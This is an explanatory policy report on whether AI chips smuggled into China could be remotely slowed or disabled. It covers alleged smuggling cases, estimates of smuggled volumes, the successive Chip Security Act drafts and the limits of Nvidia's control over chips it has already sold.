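# Remotely Restricting Smuggled AI Chips as a Means of Enforcing Export Controls

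## What would it mean to restrict a smuggled AI chip?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. It usually comes on a board inside a server, often with eight chips per server. The US government forbids exporting the most capable of these chips to China and a number of other countries without a licence, but a great many arrive in China anyway. One proposed remedy is to make chips that end up with forbidden buyers slow down or stop working. This would happen either because someone sent the chip a command or because a permission it needs had run out. A functionality restriction is any such change after sale that makes a chip slower, less capable or useless.

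Location verification is a separate, milder measure that checks whether a chip is in the place specified in its export authorization, without affecting how the chip works. People often discuss location verification and remote restriction together, and debate over the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, has covered both, but a government could adopt either without the other.

### What the controls forbid

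In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls, imposed controls on advanced computing chips and on computers that contain them. The stated purpose was to cut China off from computing power that could serve military modernization, nuclear weapons development and surveillance, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026).

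The controls have changed several times since. BIS tightened them in October 2023. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within the rules. It lifted that restriction in July, and China then limited H20 imports itself. This history comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. By March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was talking of renewed production of the stronger H200 for customers in China, according to Gerut, even though the H200 is one of the models at issue in recent smuggling prosecutions. Whether a chip in China is contraband therefore depends on when it crossed the border and under which rule, and any restriction would have to be updated as the rules change.

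Whether a chip needs an export licence also depends on where it is going and who is buying it. Until November 2026, the requirement covered shipments to about 40 countries, and shipments anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China and certain other countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A new rule that took effect on 19 November extended it. The main additions are shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS sees a risk of diversion in these countries, meaning that a lawfully exported chip could be sent on to a place or user that its authorization does not cover. Buyers with US headquarters can be exempt.

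The rule also covers chips in data centres anywhere that provide a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies over the network. TechCrunch calculated that the threshold equals the full output of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need fresh authorization if their use changes. A chip can therefore now fall out of compliance without being moved, and a location check would not detect the violation.

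### One route to China, as prosecutors describe it

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The company is not a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, gives the prosecutors' account of the route and stresses that these are allegations.

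Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia, which they identify only as Company-1, ordered servers containing Nvidia's B200, H100 and H200 chips from Super Micro and claimed to be their final user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. Company-1 then had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China, they say, though nobody involved had a licence to export them there.

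Prosecutors have said publicly only that the servers went to "final destinations in China", without naming a data centre. According to press reports summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, the intermediary was in Thailand and the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

The figure usually cited for the case, about $2.5 billion, is the value of what Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, not of what reached China. The only amount the U.S. Department of Justice gives for servers that reached China is at least about $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. In a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes, prosecutors also allege that most of what Company-1 ordered went on to China, since the company lacked the capacity to store or use so many machines.

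Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants allegedly responded with a "friendly" auditor and false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data-centre space. They also allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that had already left. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers, which they then put on the replicas.

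Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea supports the prosecutors' account but does not settle the case against the others. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was set for 2 November 2026. Chang was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea.

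Other schemes have been simpler. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) covers Alan Hao Hsu, whose company had almost no assets and was funded by more than $50 million in transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China. His shipping papers listed H100s and H200s as items such as adapter cards. By November 2026 the government had counted 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

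Existing checks sometimes work. Gerut describes an alleged attempt to buy 750 servers for $170 million through phony buyers in Thailand, which failed because of one company's compliance controls. But these checks rely on documents, boxes and stickers, all of which a determined group can fake. Once a server gets past them, its chips run as well in China as anywhere else, which a functionality restriction would be meant to prevent.

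### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated the number of smuggled chips from press reports and sales listings on the Chinese grey market. Sellers there can advertise fairly openly because reselling the chips breaks no Chinese law. CNAS used a probabilistic model that essentially multiplies the number of sellers by the volume per seller. Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Listings that stated the seller's stock implied around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, though CNAS itself considers that data patchy and probably unreliable.

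Epoch AI combined two estimates of how much AI computing capacity has been smuggled into China. It counted in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one H100, so a newer chip such as the B200 counts for more than one. The first estimate, from the export side, started with the diversions alleged in indictments and investigative journalism in 2024 and 2025, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false or overstated claims, then scaled the total up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate, from the Chinese side, used a seller-by-volume model similar to that of CNAS and gave about 700,000. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The estimate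 leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

How reliable this is depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a note, which suggests how uncertain the figure is. Two cases also account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalents in the list of known cases. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 and Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, for about 111,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China.

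The published estimates are less independent of one another than they seem. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents by starting from the CNAS figure for 2024, and half of Epoch AI's model also draws on CNAS.

Trade records provide a more independent test. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The two largest cases on Epoch AI's list imply prices of roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100-equivalent. At those prices, the $3.2 billion gap would amount to about 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents through a single country. The smaller cases imply higher prices, and so fewer chips. Customs records can disagree for innocent reasons, so this evidence is only suggestive.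 A total in the hundreds of thousands still looks reasonable, but a more exact figure would be unreliable.

Nvidia argues instead that smuggled systems work out badly for their buyers. A spokesperson told Gerut that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure", because the company provides no service or support for such systems and enforcement is "rigorous and effective". The statement included no competing count. The claim also seems at odds with resale prices, which can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's, according to Epoch AI's figures.

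### Where a restriction could sit

An AI chip needs several layers of equipment and software to do useful work, and a restriction could act at any of those layers.

The innermost layer is the hardware, the chip's circuits. Manufacturers can build in tiny fuses that store information permanently once blown and can switch off parts of the chip for good. A hardware restriction is hard to undo, but the circuits it needs must be built in before the chip leaves the factory.

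Firmware is the low-level software that runs on the chip or board and starts and manages the hardware. It helps control clock speeds, power and memory, so a new version could cap performance. However, the smuggler's customer, who has access to the machine, would have to install that version.

The same weakness is more serious for the driver, the software on the host computer through which programs use the chip. A vendor could write a driver that does not work with chips that have certain serial numbers, but the customer can keep using the old one.

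Network links carry data between chips, both within and between servers. Training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links hinder that kind of work most and have little effect on smaller jobs. Nvidia built slower links into the A800, a version of its A100 that it made for China after the 2022 controls. A functionality restriction would have to do something similar to a chip that a customer already has.

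The vendor's services (updates, technical support, spare parts and paid software) are furthest from the chip itself. Nvidia's statement implies that it already restricts smuggled systems at this level. Withholding support may make a large cluster harder to keep running, but it does not stop a working chip.

Much of the security at the inner layers depends on the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds keys and fixed code and underlies all its other security checks. When the chip powers up, the fixed code runs first. It checks the next piece of firmware for a digital signature, which only the vendor's secret key can produce, and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. That firmware can then check the next piece in the same way. If someone alters the code, the signature no longer matches and the chip won't run it. The fixed code needs the most care because nothing runs before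 it to check it.

Attestation uses a similar technique to let a chip prove its identity and what firmware it is running to an outsider. The outsider sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with a digital fingerprint of its firmware, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer. A dummy server with a borrowed sticker would fail this test. But attestation alone does not reveal where a chip is or who is using it, and the chip's holder can avoid the test by keeping the chip off the network.

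### Kinds of restriction

Proposals for remotely restricting AI chips vary more than the common label "kill switch" suggests. A kill switch stops a device remotely without its holder's consent. A backdoor is a way into a device that bypasses its normal security and is hidden or not consented to. Some designs would fit one or both descriptions, but a mechanism that the buyer knew about and accepted at purchase might fit neither.

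Mistakes do more harm when a chip is restricted than when it is only tracked. If location verification wrongly flags a chip, an official makes enquiries and an honest customer loses some time, whereas a mistaken restriction stops the customer from using the chip, possibly in the middle of paid work.

A chip can also be restricted either by sending it a stop command or by letting a permission lapse. If the restriction depends on a command, the chip runs until the message arrives, so a smuggler can protect it by blocking the message. Under a lapsing permission, the chip runs at full capacity only while it holds a valid licence, and its performance drops when the licence expires. Offline licensing is a design of this second type that needs no permanent connection. It can restrict smuggled chips that are kept disconnected, but it makes every lawful owner depend on whoever issues the licences.

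Slowing a chip is less severe than disabling it, but leaves some of its computing power available. If every smuggled chip in Epoch AI's median estimate ran at half speed, China would still have the equivalent of 330,000 H100s from smuggling. Slowing the links between chips could hinder the training of large models more while sparing a wrongly flagged customer's smaller jobs.

A restriction may be reversible or permanent. The vendor can issue a new licence or lift a speed cap, but it cannot restore a blown fuse. The difference matters because export rules can change. An H20 permanently disabled in May 2025 for lack of an export licence would still have been unusable two months later, when Washington lifted the restriction.

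A vendor's options depend on whether a chip has already been sold. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips were probably in China by the end of 2025, and a vendor can restrict those only through the hardware they shipped with and whatever software their holders choose to install. Future chips could include circuits designed for the purpose. Those circuits wouldn't affect existing chips, but smugglers' customers want new models. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's B200 and B300 generation, which was new at the time. If that demand continues, a mechanism in the next generation would reach a growing share of the illicit supply within a few years of going on sale.

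## What has the US Congress proposed?

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, told Reuters about a bill he planned to introduce within weeks. It would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking AI chips, to check that they were where their export licences allowed, and for preventing chips from starting up if they were not properly licensed under the export controls. Foster said that the tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips. Independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed.

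A boot lock is among the most severe functionality restrictions, since an unlicensed chip would not work at all. The bill that reached the House on 15 May required location verification and left the question of restricting chips to a study. Its sponsors have since removed any mention of restriction from the study.

### The bill as introduced

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the bill, and Foster co-sponsored it. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists it as H.R. 3447 (*Chip Security Act 2025*, 2025).

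The main provision of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* would give the Secretary of Commerce, whose department includes BIS, 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. The covered products are chips and computers in the advanced-computing categories of the export control list. Licence holders would also have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering, but neither requirement would change how a chip runs.

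The bill then gives the Secretary a year to assess whether chips need further security mechanisms. The assessment must cover ways to prevent tampering, ways to verify what work a chip is doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired covered products. It must also cover any other method the Secretary thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorized use.

The brief functionality clause could cover anything from a speed cap to a permanent shutdown. The bill has no provisions on who would send the command to restrict a chip, how strong the evidence of smuggling would have to be, or how an honest owner could get a wrongly restricted chip working again. Presumably the Commerce Department would have settled those matters in its regulations.

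The bill would require the Secretary to analyse how any method under study would affect chip performance, whether it could introduce new vulnerabilities, how it would benefit compliance and how easily someone could tamper with it. The Secretary would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the method at scale. That estimate matters a good deal for a functionality restriction, because a smuggling network that handles thousands of chips can spread the cost of one successful workaround over all of them.

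If the Secretary judged a mechanism appropriate, the bill would require the Secretary to mandate it for new exports within two years of finishing the assessment. The introduced bill could therefore have made functionality restrictions compulsory on exported AI chips about three years after enactment, without another vote in Congress.

Even then, the requirement would apply only to products before they are lawfully exported or transferred, so it would not affect chips already smuggled into China.

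### How the functionality clause disappeared

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other industry groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee asking it to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation. A much softer draft of the bill is dated 15 July. The timing suggests that industry pressure played a part but does not show that the letter caused the changes.

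The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces a bill's entire text. It extends the 180-day deadline to a year and lists several ways to meet the location requirement, including periodic on-site audits, certifications by US-headquartered companies that all their chips are accounted for, and signals exchanged between the chip and a trusted server. The draft is a mark-up of the earlier bill, and its renumbered list of study topics suggests that the drafters were already deleting the functionality clause.

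Six weeks later, Huizenga put the Act into an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy and authorizes military spending. Congress almost always passes the NDAA, so members often try to attach other bills to it. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), dated 29 August, the study no longer covers methods to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips or to verify workloads. It still covers "any other method" for preventing unauthorized use, access or exploitation.

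This version was clearly unfinished. Its header reads "Discussion Draft", and it contains a bracketed question about which record exporters are supposed to maintain. The Secretary's report to Congress is due after one year, but the assessment it covers may take two. The Act was still a pending bill in March 2026.

The July draft also introduced a rule of construction, which tells courts and agencies how to read the rest of the law. It says the Act should not be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a covered chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing. The draft still makes location verification mandatory. Geofencing also uses location data, but it restricts the chip so that it works only inside a permitted area.

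The wording covers much more than kill switches, since anything that slows a chip also hinders its capability. The rule also covers mechanisms that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity, and another part of it covers hardware-based location verification.

### The versions of 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new substitute version of the bill on 26 March 2026. The committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), presents the bill as a measure against smuggling and mentions location verification but not disabling chips. In the announcement, Huizenga said the text had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback.

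The central requirement of the committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), is that within a year exported chips must have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted them to destinations of concern, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that on-site audits need only be periodic, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. That worry is fair, given the alleged use of dummy servers in the Super Micro case. Rehman does not quote the study topics or the rule of construction. Huizenga's drafts from before and after March both omit the functionality clause and include the kill-switch rule, so the committee's text probably did the same.

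The later draft is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026, which Huizenga offered to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. It is weaker than the committee's text in one important respect, because the main requirement applies only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that the Commerce Department itself would send to Congress within 210 days. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. After consulting three other departments and notifying Congress, the Secretary could waive the requirements altogether if, among other conditions, they put an undue burden on US competitiveness.

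Four of the House texts compare as follows:

| House text | Deadline for the main requirement | Does the study name restriction of illicitly acquired chips? | Adding mechanisms after the study | Rule on kill switches and geofencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Yes | Secretary must require those found appropriate | None |
| Draft substitute, July 2025 | One year | Apparently deleted | Secretary must require those found appropriate | Act does not direct the Secretary to require them |
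| Defence-bill amendment, August 2025 | One year | No, but "any other method" remains | Secretary must require the enhancements identified | Act does not require the Secretary to require them |
| Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 | One year | No, but "any other method" remains | Secretary may require those found appropriate | Act does not direct the Secretary to require them |

The change from "must" to "may" in June 2026 matters as much as the missing clause. The introduced bill would have required the Secretary to impose a restriction after finding it appropriate, but under the June amendment the Secretary could decline to impose it.

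The Senate has its own defence bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4784, which was introduced and reported on 15 June 2026, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* states that the bill already includes the Chip Security Act, but describes the Act only as a crackdown on chip smuggling. The Senate's wording may differ from the House's, and these summaries do not show whether it names functionality restrictions as a subject for study or has the same rule on kill switches.

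### Does the rule forbid a kill switch?

The rules of construction in the July, August and June texts limit only what the Act can be read to require of the Secretary. They do not ban features that disable chips, though some readers have taken the Act to do so. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the draft as "prohibiting" any feature that could weaken cybersecurity or disable functionality without due process. That is stronger than the House wording, and the rules of construction do not mention due process. To ban such features, Congress could write that the Secretary may not require a kill switch, or that no one may export a chip that contains one.

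The rule restricts only the Secretary, not chip vendors. The Chip Security Act would therefore not prohibit Nvidia from designing a chip that stops working without a valid licence, telling customers about this, and selling it abroad. Other US laws, or laws in the buyer's country, might prohibit this.

The Commerce Department could still study functionality restrictions. Both defence-bill amendments would require the Secretary to examine any other method the Secretary considers appropriate for "the prevention of unauthorized use", which is the purpose of a functionality restriction. CSIS seems to read the bill partly this way, since it also says that the draft defers performance throttling until after a feasibility study. The June amendment would require the Secretary to repeat the assessment every year for three years after the first, so a design that looked impractical in 2028 could be considered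 again.

A chip company could argue against this reading because an earlier version of the bill named functionality restrictions as a subject for study, and the sponsor removed those words. A court might then be reluctant to read the same idea into a general phrase. The argument has some force, but it seems weaker against a study than against a mandate, because a study imposes nothing on anyone.

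It is less clear whether the Act would let the Secretary require a kill switch. The June amendment lets the Secretary require enhanced mechanisms, and the rule of construction excludes only reading the Act as directing the Secretary to require a kill switch. Read literally, the rule does not stop the Secretary from choosing to require one. But the Secretary's power covers improvements to mechanisms for detecting diversion, and a company would argue that disabling a chip is a different kind of measure and that Congress deliberately left it out. A Secretary who tried to require a kill switch should expect a lawsuit with an uncertain result.

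The June amendment also states that it does not limit any other enforcement authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the main US law on exports of this kind, or under any other law. So if the Commerce Department already has the power to require functionality restrictions, this version would not remove it.

Under the Act as currently drafted, BIS would learn that a chip had probably been diverted, or that its holder could not show where it was, but the chip would keep working. BIS would have to respond with the tools it already has, such as investigations, prosecutions and refusing further licences.

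### Where the defence bill stands

By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's was still the version from its Armed Services Committee. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares these two versions. The last action on S. 4784 listed by BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, is the 23 July withdrawal of a motion to begin debating it. In November, negotiators from the two chambers were working on a joint text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

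The chip provisions seem to come from the Senate. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said in November that he would work to get the provisions "currently in the Senate version" into the final bill, according to The Korea Times. This suggests, but does not prove, that the House had not adopted Huizenga's June amendment. The Senate version also includes two acts that do not deal with disabling chips. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

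Support grew during November because of a scandal at Nvidia. The New York Times reported on 29 October that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive of the cloud company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset and had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair, resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board. China's government calls the espionage allegations unfounded.

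On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its own tool for verifying chip locations (CBS News, *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Reuters suggested that this could ease some of the lawmakers' concerns (carried by The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Nvidia's decision might also weaken the industry's argument that a location requirement is impractical.

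On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Politico considered this a significant endorsement. The Trump administration had offered technical comments and some of its own provisions for the other chip bills, but by November it had endorsed none of the three. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign the defence bill with almost anything in it, because he wants the military spending.

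Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. He is not a neutral forecaster, and his estimate is not specific to the Chip Security Act.

Opponents of the chip measures want a defence bill without them. A former congressman argues in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress made a similar mistake in 1998, when he voted for a defence bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. He fears that customers will now turn to Chinese chips for the same reason. The comparison applies to any added burden on exports, but it would apply more strongly to a chip that Washington could switch off than to one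 that only reports its location.

As of 3 December, Congress had no final text. If it enacted something like the June amendment at the end of 2026, exported chips would need a way to verify whether they have been diverted by the end of 2027. The first assessment of enhanced mechanisms would be due a year later, and any resulting requirement could come as late as the end of 2030. As Rehman points out, these are the latest dates allowed, and the Commerce Department could move faster.

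### Foster's proposal for operating licences

Foster has meanwhile returned to his original idea. In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he said he would introduce a stricter bill next year requiring advanced AI chips to have a licence to operate. A chip would have to verify that its licence was valid before it could connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). The pending Chip Security Act, if passed, would instead show where chips were but provide no way to disable diverted ones, according to a summary of the magazine's article by Infobae, an Argentine news site.

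Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the Act's location requirements. He recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Former congressional staffers, however, told Semafor that Nvidia had said in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the tracking would be easy to fool. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) reposted their account. The two accounts may describe different conversations. Both concern location, so neither is evidence about whether Nvidia could prevent a chip from running.

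In May 2025 Foster spoke of chips that would not boot without a proper licence. Under his new plan, according to recent accounts, the chip would instead verify its licence before it connects, but it is unclear from these accounts what it would connect to. Keeping the cluster offline would defeat the check if the connection is to an outside network, but not if it is to the server around the chip.

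It is also unclear from the accounts whether the licences would apply to chips inside the United States, which the June amendment expressly exempts. Requiring a licence to operate a chip would be a much larger step than anything in the Chip Security Act, because every lawful owner would need one. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Foster will make his proposal as a member of the House majority.

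## Could a vendor restrict chips it has already sold?

Foster's operating licence would apply to future chips. Nvidia, which made the chips in the smuggling cases, says it cannot switch off those it has already sold. But it does control their updates, some paid software, the certificates that prove a chip is genuine, and official repairs. The power this gives it over a smuggler's customer depends mostly on whether the customer still needs anything from Nvidia.

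### Nvidia's denial

In its August 2025 blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia says that its GPUs (graphics processing units, which include its AI chips) "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia is claiming as fact that its existing chips have no such mechanisms, and arguing, mainly on security grounds, that nobody should add them. A legislator could believe the factual claim and still want a kill switch in the next generation of chips.

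The factual claim is also narrower than it sounds. The post describes kill switches as built-in controls that can remotely disable a GPU "without user knowledge and consent". A driver that the customer knowingly installed and that then slowed the chip would not fit that description. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes Nvidia as saying in December 2025 that no feature in its GPUs lets Nvidia "or a remote actor" disable them. This wording is firmer and seems to also cover mechanisms that the customer has accepted, but it does not mention slowing a chip or software on the host computer.

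The evidence that Nvidia's chips have no kill switch is largely Nvidia's own statement. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* notes that the statement came days after China's Cyberspace Administration announced an inquiry into whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to deny having a switch, since admitting to one could have shut it out of the Chinese market. But lying would also have been dangerous, because Chinese engineers have plenty of these chips to take apart. Smuggled chips have kept working in China, but this is weak evidence, because they would also keep working if a switch existed and had not been used. Still, a government planning enforcement should assume that the switch does not exist.

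### New drivers and firmware

The driver is Nvidia's most direct means of restricting chips it has already sold. But a new version that checked serial numbers against a list of diverted chips would affect only holders who installed it, and the old driver does not expire.

Nvidia also could not easily keep a new driver from a smuggler's customer. Anyone can download its data-centre drivers, so there is no customer account Nvidia could close to block access. It could start checking customers' identities before they download, but copies would spread. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that in December 2025 Washington approved licences to sell the H200 to China. The H200 and H100 both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation and use the same drivers, so a lawful Chinese buyer of H200s would have files that also run smuggled H100s. To affect only the diverted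 chips, Nvidia would have to build the serial-number check into the software, and all its lawful customers would have to run the check too.

A speed cap in new firmware would also work only if the holder installed the update. The H100 stores some of its firmware on the board, and the driver loads more when it starts, so a machine that nobody updates keeps using the copies it already has.

Firmware signing stops a holder from running altered firmware, and it needs no connection or new installation to do so. But it does not restrict a holder who keeps using the original firmware, because the original's signature remains valid.

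Signing alone therefore also does not stop someone from replacing a restrictive new version with an older, unrestricted one. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. The chip records the lowest version it will accept, typically in fuses or in memory that software can change in only one direction. Installing a new version can raise that minimum, after which the chip rejects older versions even though Nvidia signed them. However, the minimum changes only when someone runs an update on the machine, so Nvidia cannot raise it on a chip it cannot reach. The strength of the H100's rollback protection matters only if the holder has already installed a new version.

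Nvidia could try to get operators to install a restrictive update by bundling it with a security fix or a speed improvement. But a careful operator would test the update on one server first. If it permanently disabled that eight-chip server, the operator of a 1,000-chip cluster would lose less than 1% of its chips and would not update the rest. A restriction that took effect months later might go undetected in such a test, but a hidden, delayed shutdown is very close to what Nvidia has promised never to build.

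### Paid software and certificates

Nvidia already limits the performance of its virtual GPU software for users without a valid licence. The software divides a chip among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on one server. An unlicensed virtual machine runs normally for a short time after starting, and then the software slows it down. This resembles a permission that lapses, but it applies only when a chip is shared this way. Someone without a licence can still run the chip directly with Nvidia's free driver and its free programming tools, CUDA. Disconnecting from the internet does not necessarily end a licence either, because Nvidia lets customers run a licence server on their own premises.

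Nvidia's other main subscription, AI Enterprise, provides tested versions of AI software along with patches and technical support. Losing it would be a nuisance for a company without strong engineers, but much of the software has free equivalents, including PyTorch, the open-source framework that many developers use to build and train models.

Attestation certificates give Nvidia a different kind of control. Nvidia explains how they work in Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring data-centre chips. A small program on the host computer sends the GPU's signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the board's firmware. The customer then sees a pass or a fail on a dashboard.

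Nvidia could revoke a diverted chip's certificate or make the chip fail this check. The holder could then no longer prove to anyone relying on Nvidia's answer that the chip was genuine and ran approved firmware. But as Nvidia describes the system, the result goes to the monitoring service, and a failure does not stop the chip. A holder who never connects the chip to the service loses this proof but can still use all of the chip's computing power.

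Nvidia also says the agent is not a hidden means of control, since customers install it themselves and it "cannot modify GPU configurations". Nvidia is publishing the agent's code, so outsiders can check what the agent does, but they cannot check the closed firmware beneath it. Within Fleet Intelligence, attestation works only on the two newest generations, Blackwell (which includes the B200) and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor an H100 but cannot attest it. TRT World reported in December 2025, however, that Nvidia was exploring ways to extend its location feature to older chips.

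Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that checks where chips are. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery, according to CBS News. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or punish companies that ignore it. The obvious penalty is to stop selling to them. That could matter a great deal to a cloud company planning its next purchase, but much less to a buyer in China who gets chips through a broker.

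### A disconnected cluster of 1,000 H100s

Suppose that a smuggling network has delivered 125 servers, each with eight H100s, to a data centre in China. The operator keeps the servers offline and never changes the software they arrived with. Staff use disks to bring in data and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose also that Nvidia knows the serial number of every chip in the cluster, though in practice it might not.

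| What Nvidia controls | What it could take away | When it takes effect | Effect on this cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drivers and firmware | Speed, or all use of the chip | When the holder installs them | None |
| Firmware signing | The ability to run altered firmware | Whenever the chip loads firmware | None while the original firmware stays in place |
| Rollback protection | The ability to return to an old version | After the holder installs a newer version | None |
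| Subscription licences | Full-speed virtual machines, supported software | When the holder uses the licensed product | None if the chips run directly |
| Attestation certificates | Proof of the chip's identity and firmware | When someone checks the proof with Nvidia | None on the operator's own work |
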